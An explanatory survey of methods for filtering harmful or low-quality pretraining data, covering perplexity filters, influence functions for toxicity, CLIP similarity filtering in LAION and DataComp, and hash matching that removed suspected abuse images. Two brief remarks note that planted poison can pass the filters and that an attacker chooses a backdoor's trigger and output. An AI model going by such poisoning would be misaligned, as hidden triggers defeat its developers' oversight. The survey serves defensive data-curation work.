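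Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference for good text, so a formal reference corpus doesn't always put dialect at a disadvantage. The comparison also depends on an automatic classifier that identified the dialect of each page. When speakers of African American Language checked pages from another web corpus, they found features of the language in only 31% of the pages the classifier gave a probability of 0.8 to 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the misidentified documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so some of the measured bias may be against lists rather than dialect.

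*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that pipelines like CCNet in effect filter out minority dialects and languages with few resources. One reason is that language identification is unreliable for them. Another is that a perplexity model trained on a small Wikipedia may overfit and assign high perplexity to any other text in the language.

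Separate cut-offs for each language reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which describes synthetic training text for Indian languages, reports setting each language's cut-off at the 80th percentile of perplexity in a set of clean samples. Such a cut-off necessarily rejects a fifth of the clean samples. The developers then inspected the results and raised the cut-off for languages in which the filter was flagging good text. CCNet's three equal bands have a similar weakness, because a developer who discards every tail loses a third of the pages in each language, however many are bad.

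The share of text a filter removes can depend more on its reference text than on the group that a page discusses. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested filters that measure similarity to a reference corpus. This method differs from perplexity but also depends on a model of good text. A filter that used Wikipedia as its reference removed 11% to 17% of mentions of people, depending on their gender and origin, while one that used a collection of web text removed 33% to 45%.

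### Which band makes the best training data

CCNet treats low perplexity as a sign of quality, but training on the lowest-perplexity text does not necessarily produce the best language model. *When Less is More* tested this on 7.6 billion tokens from the May 2022 snapshot of Common Crawl, split into sequences of 2,048 tokens and ranked by perplexity. It kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the sequences, taken from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking, and trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each selection. It then measured how well each model predicted other text from the same snapshot.

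Training on the middle of the perplexity ranking gave the best results. With a 52-billion-parameter scoring model, training on the middle half of the data lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Training on the lowest-perplexity sequences gave the worst results, and larger scoring models made them worse still. The middle band again did better than a random selection when the models trained on the selected data had 1.5 billion parameters.

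The two scores in the comparison that needed more compute did no better than random pruning. One measured the distance between a partly trained model's predictions and the actual tokens. The other measured memorization by giving a model 32 tokens from its training data and counting how many of the next 32 it reproduced exactly.

The low-perplexity band probably did badly because much of it was repetitive. The samples the paper shows from the 52-billion-parameter model's ranking include near-identical passages from website terms of use, which a large model can predict almost word for word. A new model learns little from another copy of the same passage, and a training set dominated by boilerplate lacks the variety of the test text.

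This seems to conflict with the CCNet result, in which the head produced the best word embeddings, but the two teams started from different data. For *When Less is More*, rule-based filters had already removed repetitive documents and pages full of special characters, so the high-perplexity band probably contained less junk than CCNet's tail. The scoring models also differed. A large neural model can use much more context than four tokens to identify a standard legal passage. There is some support for using Wikipedia as a reference. In a comparison of 124-million-parameter scoring models, the best selection by a model trained on Wikipedia gave a test perplexity 0.69% lower than the best by a model trained on Common Crawl.

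The band that is best for capability is not necessarily the one with the least harmful text. In the 2021 audit, the middle band had the smallest share of pages flagged by Delimit and the smallest share with ten or more hateful terms. A developer who kept only that band for performance would therefore also have reduced flagged hate, though only slightly by Delimit's measure. Discarding the head and the tail would have removed 73% of the pages Delimit flagged, compared with 67% if the same number of pages had been discarded at random. But the head had the smallest share of pages with ten or more sexual terms, at 0.08% compared with 0.13% in the middle.

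This comparison is rough because the two studies used different scoring models and data. *When Less is More* can't settle the question because the team had filtered out explicit and toxic text before the experiments.

### Using the losses of many models

A different way to use perplexity dispenses with the clean reference text. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, looked for websites on which better models also have lower prediction loss. They took 90 public language models and measured each model's loss on 9,841 web domains, as well as its error on a benchmark. For each domain, they compared every pair of models k and l:

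γ = Σ sign(y_k − y_l) × ( rank(x_k) − rank(x_l) )

Here y is a model's error on the benchmark and x is its loss on the domain. γ is high for a domain if the models that predict it well also do well on the benchmark. For example, three models might have benchmark errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If their losses on a domain are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and γ is 8 when the sum counts each pair in both orders. If the losses are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 instead, γ is −8.

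Thrush and colleagues selected domains in descending order of γ until they had enough tokens, then trained a classifier to recognise similar individual pages. In tests with models of 160 million parameters on eight benchmarks, the method outperformed random selection and an established method based on overlapping word sequences, and roughly matched the best hand-designed quality classifier. In later experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, its advantage generally grew with scale when the team started from raw web data. It brought no benefit on a collection that had already been extensively filtered.

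This approach relies on a choice of benchmark instead of the judgement that Wikipedia is clean. The benchmarks in these experiments tested abilities such as answering science questions and predicting the last word of a passage, so a high γ indicates usefulness for those abilities.

In principle, a developer could use a test of dangerous knowledge as the benchmark and discard the domains with the highest γ. But models with more dangerous knowledge tend to be more capable in general, so they would also have lower losses on many harmless websites. The developer would have to separate dangerous knowledge from general ability, for example by comparing models that do equally well on ordinary benchmarks but differ on the test of dangerous knowledge. There might be too few such models, or the differences between them might be too small, to rank thousands of domains reliably.

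## Scores built from a sample of harmful examples

CCNet ranks pages by how little they resemble clean text, so its tail mixes harmful pages with jargon and keyword lists. *Perplexed by Quality* (Jansen, Tong and colleagues, 2022) reverses the method by training the same kind of n-gram model on a seed set of only adult web pages. It then flags the documents with the lowest perplexity, because a page that this model predicts well probably resembles pornography.

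### The seed set and the model

The adult pages came from OSCAR 22.01, an open corpus extracted from Common Crawl, whose metadata marks some documents as "adult". *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which introduced this version, describes its annotations as automatic. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (Brandizzi, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2024), which later used the score, traces the adult content to the UT1 blocklist, a public list of web addresses sorted by category. The seed set therefore relies on human judgements about websites, and nobody had to read the individual pages. As a result, the adult label includes even terms-of-use pages on listed sites and misses pornography on unlisted ones.

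Jansen and colleagues first trained a model on 2,634 adult pages. They chose a perplexity cut-off of 2,906, which best separated harmful from harmless documents in a validation set, and reached a macro F1 of 78.4%. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless documents, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They then trained a larger model on 23,702 adult pages from the first 900 English files of the corpus. The best cut-off fell to 13.51, and macro F1 on a separate test set was 99%.

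### One gigabyte of web text

They also compared the score with ordinary classifiers, DistilBERT (a small neural language model) and FastText (a simpler classifier built for speed). They trained both on tweets labelled for hate speech and bullying. They trained FastText again on 3,292 adult pages from OSCAR and 3,420 harmless texts from The Pile, a collection of text from many sources. Each method then processed one gigabyte of OSCAR text.

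| Method | Macro F1 in testing | Documents flagged | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, trained on tweets | 91% | 78.7% | 23,529 |
| FastText, trained on tweets | 89% | 74.8% | 42 |
| FastText, trained on OSCAR and The Pile | 91% | 65.4% | 44 |
| Perplexity below 4.22 | 94% | 0.49% | about 50 |
| Perplexity below 5.31 | 98% | 0.79% | about 50 |
| Perplexity below 13.51 | 99% | 1.01% | about 50 |

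The classifiers did well in testing, but it is not credible that most of the web is harmful. The team blamed the first two failures on the difference between tweets and web pages. The third classifier probably failed because of its harmless examples, which came from sources such as Wikipedia, YouTube subtitles and company emails. Every crawled web page in its training data was an adult page, so FastText could have learned to recognise web pages in general. The perplexity model had no harmless examples, so it couldn't make this mistake. The comparison therefore doesn't show that perplexity is better than a classifier trained with ordinary web pages as its harmless class. FastText was also as fast as the perplexity model.

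### Why the test results do not establish precision

A filter can flag a realistic number of pages and still flag the wrong ones. The high F1 doesn't rule this out, because 37% of the test documents were harmful. In 1,000 such documents, a score that flags every harmful document and 1% of the harmless ones would flag 370 harmful documents and about 6 harmless ones, a precision of 98%. If only 0.1% of web pages are harmful, the same score would flag 1,000 harmful pages and 9,990 harmless ones in a million, a precision of 9%. The harmless test documents also came from The Pile, so the test left out the ordinary web pages that a filter is most likely to confuse with adult ones.

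Better evidence comes from two corpus files of about 119,000 pages each, on which Jansen and colleagues compared the score's flags with the existing adult labels. The score flagged all 28 labelled pages in a file that had supplied pages for training, but only 4 of 31 in a file the model had not seen. Recall on the unseen file was therefore 13%, although with so few labelled pages the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%. The score flagged 1.03% of all pages in that file, so its lift over random removal was about 12.5.

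It also flagged 1,225 pages in the unseen file that had no adult label. The team interpreted such pages as harmful text missing a label. Precision was between 0.3%, if all 1,225 were false alarms, and 100%, if all were harmful. In the latter case, the blocklist had missed nearly all the adult pages. Checking a hundred of these pages by hand would narrow the range considerably.

The cut-offs may explain why recall was so much lower in the unseen file. An n-gram model rarely reaches a perplexity as low as 13.51 on new prose, so the larger model was probably matching passages from its training data, such as templates that many adult sites share. If so, the score mainly finds near-copies of the seed set and can miss adult sites with their own wording. The team similarly suggested that adult material differs greatly between files and that the model had learned only the kinds in the first 900.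 They proposed training on all the adult-labelled pages in each language.

### Use in later corpora

The score has since come into regular use. OSCAR's January 2023 release added adult-content detection with an n-gram model (OSCAR, 2023). Its documentation describes the perplexity as metadata attached to each document, so users choose their own cut-off.

Brandizzi and colleagues report that OpenGPT-X, a project to build language models for the major European languages, discarded every web document with a perplexity below 5 under the harmful-content model. If the model behaved as it did in the 2022 comparison, this cut-off would remove only between 0.49% and 0.79% of English pages. But a cut-off lower than 13.51 can't achieve higher recall than the 13.51 cut-off did.

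### Comparing two models

Low perplexity under a model of adult text has two possible causes. The page may resemble adult text, or it may be easy for any model to predict. Adding a model of clean text can separate these cases. For a text x of N tokens, the score is

score(x) = (1/N) × [ log p(x | harmful) − log p(x | clean) ]

where each probability comes from the model trained on that kind of text. The score equals the logarithm of the clean model's perplexity minus the logarithm of the harmful model's. A positive score means that the harmful model predicts the text better. The perplexities in this example are invented:

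| Document | Perplexity, adult model | Perplexity, clean model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie notice | 4 | 3 | −0.29 |
| News report | 400 | 150 | −0.98 |
| Explicit story in conventional prose | 200 | 600 | 1.10 |
| Harmless blog comment | 500 | 1,500 | 1.10 |

Adult sites carry cookie notices too, so the adult model predicts the notice very well. With a cut-off of 5, the single-model score flags the notice and keeps the explicit story. Raising the cut-off above 200 flags both. The two-model score avoids flagging the notice because the clean model predicts it even better than the adult model does.

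The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that if the two models gave each text's true probability among harmful and clean pages, no other score could achieve higher recall at the same false-alarm rate on texts of equal length. Dividing by N gives up this guarantee for texts of different lengths, but it keeps long documents from getting extreme scores just because they are long. Real models only approximate the true probabilities, and the clean model has to cover every kind of harmless page. A clean model trained on Wikipedia may predict informal writing worse than the adult model does, and the blog comment would then get the same score as the explicit story. A second model trained on an unsorted sample of the web, most of which is harmless, would probably score the comment more accurately.

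Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KenLM*, tested a similar score. They trained a "good" n-gram model on academic papers and textbook-style material, and a "bad" one on a million tweets and 776,142 spam messages. To put the two models' perplexities on the same scale, they subtracted each model's mean and divided by its standard deviation. They then computed 0.7 times the good model's value minus 0.3 times the bad model's, and kept the documents with low combined scores.

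The evaluation used 211 million web documents and measured how many of the pages that a separate classifier rated educational survived filtering. When the filter kept 30% of the corpus, the good model alone retained 70.6% of these pages, a FastText classifier trained on the same data retained 74.6%, and the good and bad models together retained 81.9%. Adding the bad model raised the processing time on a 128-core machine from 2,234 to 3,928 seconds and cost about a dollar more.

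These figures measure how many good pages were kept, so they can't be used to calculate recall for harmful pages. The examples that the good model let through but the combination removed included a politely written advertisement for online roulette, which fits the reasoning for using two models. But when Kim and colleagues trained the bad model only on datasets of hate speech and profanity, the combination kept 73.2% of the educational pages, the lowest figure for any seed they tried. They suggested that these datasets contain so much offensive language that they resemble web text less than tweets and spam do. A developer who builds a seed set from standard hate-speech collections may therefore get a model of those collections rather than of hateful web pages.

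### Matching loss curves

Anwar and colleagues also asked whether changes in a model's response to an example during training could reveal harmful data. *Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) uses such changes to categorize the training images of an image classifier. The method records the model's loss on each image at the end of every epoch, or pass through the training data, to produce a loss curve. Some of these images are probes, which are small sets of images whose categories are known. For each remaining image, the method finds the 20 probe curves closest to its own in Euclidean distance. The estimated probability that the image belongs to a category is the share of those 20 curves that come from that category.

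Suppose that over three epochs a typical probe has losses of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and a mislabelled probe has losses of 6, 5 and 3. An image with losses of 5.5, 4.0 and 2.5 is 5.5 from the typical curve and 1.2 from the mislabelled one. If 14 of its 20 nearest neighbours are mislabelled probes, the method gives it a 70% probability of being mislabelled.

The team made 250 training probes per category without human annotation. They gave some images random labels, added noise to others, and used an existing score to select typical and atypical images. On separate test probes from ImageNet, the method identified the correct category about 82% of the time for the four categories easiest to separate, where guessing would give 25%. Adding two categories whose curves overlapped with others reduced accuracy to about 78%.

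None of the probes represented harmful content. Siddiqui and colleagues cited screening for toxic or unsafe material as a case where extensive human labour is undesirable or even unethical, which is one reason they preferred machine-made probes. But adding noise to a photograph cannot turn it into an abusive image, so someone would have to collect harmful probes. The closest test used real examples of minority groups in two image datasets, such as birds photographed against an unusual background. With the full validation set as probes, the method found other minority examples as well as or better than an earlier method that looked for images the model was slow to learn.

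It is unclear whether harmful text would have a distinctive curve. A mislabelled image stands out because its label conflicts with what it shows, so the model keeps getting it wrong. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and a fluent racist essay contains no comparable conflict. Its curve could closely resemble those of other political essays. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged that the method works only if the curves of different categories are separable, and left other domains to future work. Mislabelled images remain a natural application. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) summarises each image's sequence of losses with six features, such as its average loss early in training, to find errors in medical datasets.

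Recording loss curves adds little compute when a model makes many passes over its data anyway, as image classifiers do. Language models often train on most documents only once, so a developer would have to run saved versions of the model over the corpus to obtain a curve. Computing a loss takes about a third of the compute of a training step, so running ten versions would take more than three times the compute of the original training run. Using a model with a hundredth of the parameters would reduce this to about 3% of the original run's compute, but its curves might be less informative.

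### Tracing toxic output to training text

Influence functions start from what the trained model does. They estimate how a particular output would change if a training example counted slightly more. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, used them to find text that makes language models toxic. Their seed set consists of queries, each a prompt with a toxic completion. For a training example x and a query q with prompt p and completion c, the influence is

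influence(x, q) = −∇log Pr(c | p)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

L(x) is the model's loss on x, and ∇ marks a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes with each of the model's weights. H describes the curvature of the loss and adjusts for how strongly each weight affects it. Suppose a model has two weights and H leaves the gradients unchanged. If the query's gradient is (1, 0) and the example's is (−0.5, 0.2), the influence is 0.5, so training harder on the example makes the toxic completion more likely. An example with gradient (0.3, −0.9) has an influence of −0.3, so training harder on it makes the completion less likely. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so the team used an approximation.

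The queries came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public benchmark, and were selected with Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. About 20,000 queries counted as toxic and 64,000 as non-toxic, but 10,000 in total worked almost as well. Nobody labelled the queries for this purpose, but the seed set still depends on the judgements used in Detoxify's training.

Plain influence scores worked badly. The team trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, removed the most influential documents and trained it again. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model's perplexity 21% worse. Common words and punctuation often had high influence, and a single score for a long document could hide a short toxic passage.

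IF-GUIDE therefore subtracts each example's influence on non-toxic queries and scores every token separately. It prioritises documents with many tokens in the top 1% of scores, then selects those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus. Training penalises the model for assigning high probability to the selected tokens. The results below are for a model with 410 million parameters. Toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic according to Detoxify.

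| Treatment of the training data | Toxicity | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 20.80 |
| Remove examples containing listed words | 42.4% | 20.61 |
| Remove examples that Detoxify flags | 33.4% | 20.60 |
| Leave out the tokens that IF-GUIDE selects | 26.3% | 20.78 |
| Penalise those tokens | 8.5% | 21.88 |

Influence scores do moderately better than Detoxify when the selected tokens are simply left out, which is the relevant comparison for pruning. Most of the remaining improvement comes from the penalty, which requires keeping the toxic text in the training data. The large reductions also depend partly on using Detoxify both to choose the queries and to judge the results. When Coalson and colleagues switched to a classifier for implicit toxicity, the full IF-GUIDE method reduced the figure from 56.2% to 24.4%, a factor of 2.3 instead of almost 7. Removing examples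 with Detoxify reduced it only to 39.7%.

On average, two scoring models shared about 45% of the tokens they selected, far more than the 2% expected by chance, and their selections reduced toxicity by similar amounts. More than half of one model's selection can therefore be replaced without much effect on the result. The selected tokens may be useful for training, but a developer could not treat them as an inventory of the corpus's toxic content. Some irrelevant documents, such as pages dominated by repeated tokens, also still had high influence.

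Scoring a billion tokens with a model of about 1 billion parameters took 145 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Faster arithmetic and a 160-million-parameter scoring model reduced this to 7.5 hours. At that rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take 112,500 hours, or less than five days on 1,000 processors. A large developer could afford that, but the scores would be useful only if such a small model can identify the right text for a much larger one. In the pretraining experiments, the scoring model was at most about 7.5 times smaller than the model being trained. In fine-tuning, scores from a 1-billion-parameter model reduced toxicity in a 12-billion-parameter model, the largest tested. Coalson and colleagues consider the method impractical for commercial models with hundreds of billions of parameters and suggest applying it only to a promising part of the corpus.

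### Harms missing from the seed set

A developer can adapt any of these scores to a new definition of harm by replacing the seed set, which is not possible with prototype distance. The scores also depend on the seed set covering every kind of harm the developer wants to remove. In the OSCAR metadata, perplexity is labelled as a measure of harmful content, although the model was trained on adult pages. Sexual pages made up only about 54% of the toxic pages in the raw Common Crawl sample that Mendu and colleagues labelled, so removing only the sexual pages would leave about 46% of the toxic pages in the corpus.

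The two-model score can even make a harmful document less likely to be removed if the seed set lacks that kind of harm. Suppose an extremist essay written like an encyclopedia article has a perplexity of 900 under the adult model and 300 under the clean one. Its score is −1.10, lower than the news report's in the earlier example, so the essay would be among the last documents removed. Loss-curve matching has a related problem because its probabilities always add up to one across the probe categories, so an image of an unknown kind still receives the label of the nearest probes. A developer could set aside images that are far from every probe, but would then need another way to tell the harmful ones from those that are only unusual.

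The sample can also leave gaps in language coverage. OSCAR 22.01 covers 153 languages, and Jansen and colleagues judged that 35 of them might have enough adult-labelled data for their method. An n-gram model trained on English pornography is of little use for scoring a page in Gujarati. Influence scores might transfer better if the model represents the same idea similarly across languages, but the IF-GUIDE experiments did not test this.

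Influence functions do have one advantage here. Their seed set describes outputs, so they could find documents that raise the probability of a harmful answer without resembling it. With queries about dangerous biology, for example, the method might identify virology papers that contain no objectionable language. However, the experiments tested only toxicity, and influence scores for dangerous knowledge could also pick out general biology papers. For planted poison, the developer may not be able to write the queries, because the attacker chooses both the prompt that triggers the misbehaviour and the output it produces.

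## Image-text similarity in LAION and DataComp

LAION and DataComp, the largest open image datasets, were filtered by scoring how well each image matched its own caption and discarding the pairs that matched badly. This method needs no harmful examples to start from. Unlike prototype distance, the score doesn't depend on the other examples in the dataset.

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, used image-text similarity to filter LAION-400M in 2021 and then the much larger LAION-5B. Both datasets pair captions with links to images on the web. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways of filtering image-text data, also used this filter. Stability AI trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, so the choice of filter affected a widely used product.

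### How CLIP becomes a filter

The captions come from alt text, the description that a web page attaches to an image for people who use screen readers. Many site owners leave it out or write it to attract search engines. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text. Of the images with alt text, 10.9% had useless descriptions such as "blank". A crawl therefore collects many images whose text does not describe them.

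CLIP, the OpenAI model behind the filter, turns images and texts into embeddings that can be compared with each other. At each training step, it embeds a batch of images and their captions, and computes the cosine similarity s_ij of every image i with every caption j. The loss for image i is

loss = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where τ sets how much a difference in similarity counts. Suppose a batch has three pairs and τ is 0.1. If an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of the other two, the fraction is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. Raising the similarity with its own caption to 0.4 reduces the loss to 0.09. A matching loss compares each caption with every image. Training lowers both, which pulls true pairs together and pushes the other combinations apart.

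This loss depends only on relative similarity, so a caption can fit its image well with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The LAION-400M developers discarded every pair below 0.3 and kept 413,871,335. They lowered the threshold to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The DataComp team kept the best-matching 30% of CommonPool, its collection of 12.8 billion pairs. For the version of CLIP that Hong and colleagues later audited, the threshold was 0.243. Both teams chose thresholds that improved the models they trained on the filtered data, as measured by tests such as classifying ImageNet photographs.

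The method is cheap, and LAION estimated in 2021 that every $5,000 in donations would add at least a billion pairs. It also needs no harm labels, because CLIP learned from captions that people had written for other reasons. But OpenAI has never released the 400 million pairs it used to train the original model, so outsiders can't check which associations the filter learned from them.

### A good match can be harmful

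The score measures whether a caption fits its image. The four pairs below are illustrative, with invented similarities.

| Image | Caption | Similarity | Result at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | "Brown dog running on a beach" | 0.34 | Keep |
| Dog on a beach | "IMG_2041" | 0.14 | Discard |
| Man being beaten | Accurate description that mocks the victim | 0.32 | Keep |
| Man being beaten | "Click here to read more" | 0.12 | Discard |

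The filter discards half of all pairs and half of the harmful ones, so its lift is 1. It keeps the worst pair, in which both the image and the text are abusive, because the text describes the image accurately. A poisoned pair can pass the filter for the same reason.

On real data, lift depends on how people caption harmful images. The filter will keep more images than average from pornographic websites if they describe their pictures in detail to attract search traffic, and fewer if they attach the same list of keywords to every picture.

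CLIP can also wrongly score an abusive caption above an accurate one. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, tested two captions on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The caption describing her as an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, and the one describing her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore have kept only the sexist caption. In a similar test, a false claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya passed the threshold, but a factual description of his portrait did not.

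These tests show that such errors can happen, but not how often they do in LAION. The housewife caption mentions two visible details that the other lacks, the smile and the jumpsuit, which could explain its higher score. Stronger evidence of bias comes from OpenAI's own evaluation, which Birhane and colleagues cite. In that evaluation, CLIP assigned about 14% of images of Black people to categories such as "gorilla", "thief" or "criminal". A model with those associations could give a racist caption a high score.

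### Pornography and hate in LAION

For the same 2021 audit, Birhane and colleagues typed ordinary words into a public search tool for LAION-400M. Words such as "aunty", "Nigerian" and "big" returned pornographic images, some showing sexual violence. Because the tool used CLIP to choose its results, they could have reflected CLIP's associations more than the contents of the dataset. For three of the search terms, the team therefore also counted the captions containing the term and checked whether the caption or web address included any of seven words, such as "porn" and "sex".

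| Term in caption | Pairs | Share with a listed word | Of these, share that LAION had tagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34.1% | 1.4% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 8.6% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.5% | 9.9% |

LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the whole dataset was unsafe. The audit doesn't directly contradict that estimate, because the team chose search terms that had already returned pornography. The word list was also crude because it included "hot". If the search matched parts of words, it counted every web address containing "photo" as sexual. The searches show that LAION-400M contained explicit and violent material, but the percentages are unreliable.

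Captions can be harmful even when the image is not. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran an automatic hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. It flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-2B-en captions. The rate may be higher in LAION-2B-en because it used a lower similarity threshold or because it drew on worse parts of Common Crawl, and the comparison can't separate the two.

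The team then tested whether LAION's image-safety score would have caught the hateful captions. The score comes from a classifier trained on labelled data, which uses CLIP embeddings of the images and never processes the text. Its correlation with the detector's scores was only 0.227 for hate, 0.215 for text aimed at a particular group, and 0.076 for aggression.

A weak correlation between unsafe images and hateful captions can still give a high lift when both are rare. Among pairs whose image had an unsafe score of 0.5 or more, LAION's suggested cut-off, 6.25% had a hateful caption, compared with 0.24% of the rest. Discarding these pairs would therefore remove hateful captions with a lift of about 18. On these figures, the filter would discard only about 1.7% of all pairs, so its recall would be about 31%. The hateful captions it missed would include some that Birhane and colleagues found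 paired with inoffensive images, describing sexual violence against women.

Much of the overlap may be pornography. The paper gives two examples of text that the detector rated as hateful. One describes a sadomasochistic scene, and the other is a partisan complaint about spending on immigrants, which many people would not call hate speech. Neither result measures the similarity filter directly, because every caption in the samples had already passed it.

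### What the filter discards in DataComp

Hong and colleagues could compare pairs before and after filtering because DataComp publishes its unfiltered pool. They applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%, or 3.84 million. They then used a commercial database that sorts websites by category to look up the sources of about 400,000 of the pairs. One category covers pornography, nudity, extremism and violence. They also read the text of the pairs from sites in that category and marked what was sexually explicit. Their counts are enough to calculate recall and lift.

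| | Before filtering | After filtering | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from sites in the unsafe category | 4,104 | 1,038 | 75% | 1.07 |
| Those with sexually explicit text | 211 | 11 | 95% | 1.35 |

Discarding 70% of the pairs at random would give a recall of 70%, and the highest possible lift is 1.43. For unsafe websites as a whole, the filter was barely better than chance. It removed explicit text much more effectively, which is surprising because the score doesn't measure explicitness. DataComp's developers had already discarded pairs whose image or text their safety detectors flagged, so many of the remaining explicit captions may have accompanied innocuous images they didn't match. If so, the high recall would disappear in a pool that still contained the explicit images.

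Even this recall leaves a lot of material in a dataset of billions. Eleven pairs in 400,000 correspond to about 350,000 pairs in the full pool. That figure covers only English text from websites in the unsafe category, and the team did not look at the images.

The filter had a much stronger effect on language. English made up 35.5% of a sample of 100,000 captions, and 48% of the English captions passed. The overall pass rate was 30%, so only about 20% of the other captions can have passed, and the English share rose to about 57%. CLIP learned from English text and matches images to captions in other languages less well. An abusive image is therefore more likely to be removed if its caption is in Bengali than if it is in English.

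Filtering also changed which people appear in the data. Amazon's face-analysis software found exactly one face in each of 11,000 images that Hong and colleagues tested. It classified 42.1% more images as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Captions containing words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than those mentioning other identities. The software and the keywords are only rough indicators of who is in a picture, and the team did not establish whether CLIP's biases or differences between websites caused the gaps.

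Stock photo websites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next. Their owners have a commercial reason to describe each picture accurately. The score detects this accuracy, which is largely unrelated to whether a picture is safe.

### Matching against known abuse images

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) relied mainly on hash matching to find images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. A hash is a short code computed from a file. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 changes completely if one pixel changes, so it identifies only exact copies. A perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA changes little when someone resizes or recompresses an image, so it can also find altered copies. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of images that specialists have judged illegal, and a developer can check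 a dataset against those lists without viewing or possessing the images.

404 Media reported that Thiel began with links that LAION's own classifier had marked unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that more than 32 million entries were examined. Thiel also searched for the nearest neighbours of confirmed matches in embedding space and ran classifiers to find images missing from the hash lists. These methods found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. All of these image-text pairs had passed CLIP filtering.

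LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It checked the whole dataset against 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and another 3,114 from Thiel (LAION, 2024). It already had hashes of its own images, which it had computed in 2023 to detect attackers who replace the image behind a link. As a result of the comparison, it removed 2,236 of the 5.8 billion links.

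LAION calls its figure of 2,236 links an upper bound, because many of them were probably dead, and cites it to refute claims of many thousands. The Stanford researchers had called their own count of 1,008 "a significant undercount". The two positions are compatible because LAION's bound covers only images its partners already knew about, and matching cryptographic hashes misses altered copies.

LAION's figures show how incomplete a hash list can be. The two organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 of the 2,236 matches, so at least 1,089 came only from Thiel's much shorter list. Without his investigation, checking against 16.2 million hashes would have missed about half of the suspected links that LAION removed.

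LAION therefore combined hash matching with broader filters. From one release it removed 65 million pairs that had both suspicious keywords and a very high safety-classifier score (the cut-off was 0.95), or about 29,000 pairs for every hash match. From a stricter release it removed 176 million pairs, 3% of the dataset, using a lower cut-off. But 92 images on Thiel's list scored below 0.95, so the classifier was not a reliable substitute for hashes.

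### Removing material without pointing to it

The warning by Reuel and colleagues about comparing versions of a dataset applied to this revision. If LAION had deleted only the 2,236 matches, anyone comparing the old and new versions would have obtained a list of links to suspected abuse images, some of them still online. LAION therefore hid the matches among tens of millions of other deletions. People who hold copies or derived datasets can delete all the removed links without learning which ones were suspect.

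Some people want lists of removed material, even for less serious categories. In the Hugging Face post *Can you release a list of all images that were filtered out*, the user jrtayloriv asked for the identifiers of every image removed from LAION as sexually explicit, to train models on those images.

The secrecy makes a filter harder to evaluate. Outsiders can't measure LAION's precision from the published difference, because it doesn't separate hash matches from other deletions. They can't measure recall either, because they don't know which illegal images remain. Yet it was outside audits that first found the problem. Human Rights Watch (2024) identified private photographs of children after reviewing less than 0.0001% of the dataset, which was possible only because LAION publishes its data. The same openness also helps people who want to misuse the data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*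 (2025) points out that a search tool for LAION-5B could help people find and report their own images, but could equally help someone gather personal information about others.

Revising the dataset also does not fix copies already in use. The Stanford team advised anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have an intermediary clean it (Fortune, 2023). Human Rights Watch observed that models trained on the old version cannot unlearn the images.

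### Filters in newer datasets

Later developers have added dedicated safety checks instead of relying on image-text similarity. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a dataset built from Re-LAION-5B, so it benefits from the hash matching. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) describes PixelProse, whose developers started from collections that others had already filtered for explicit content and checked the images against PhotoDNA. They removed all 92 matches but thought they were likely to be false alarms, because a Google safety classifier had not flagged them. The lack of a flag is weak evidence, since LAION's classifier had also missed some of the abuse images that Thiel found.

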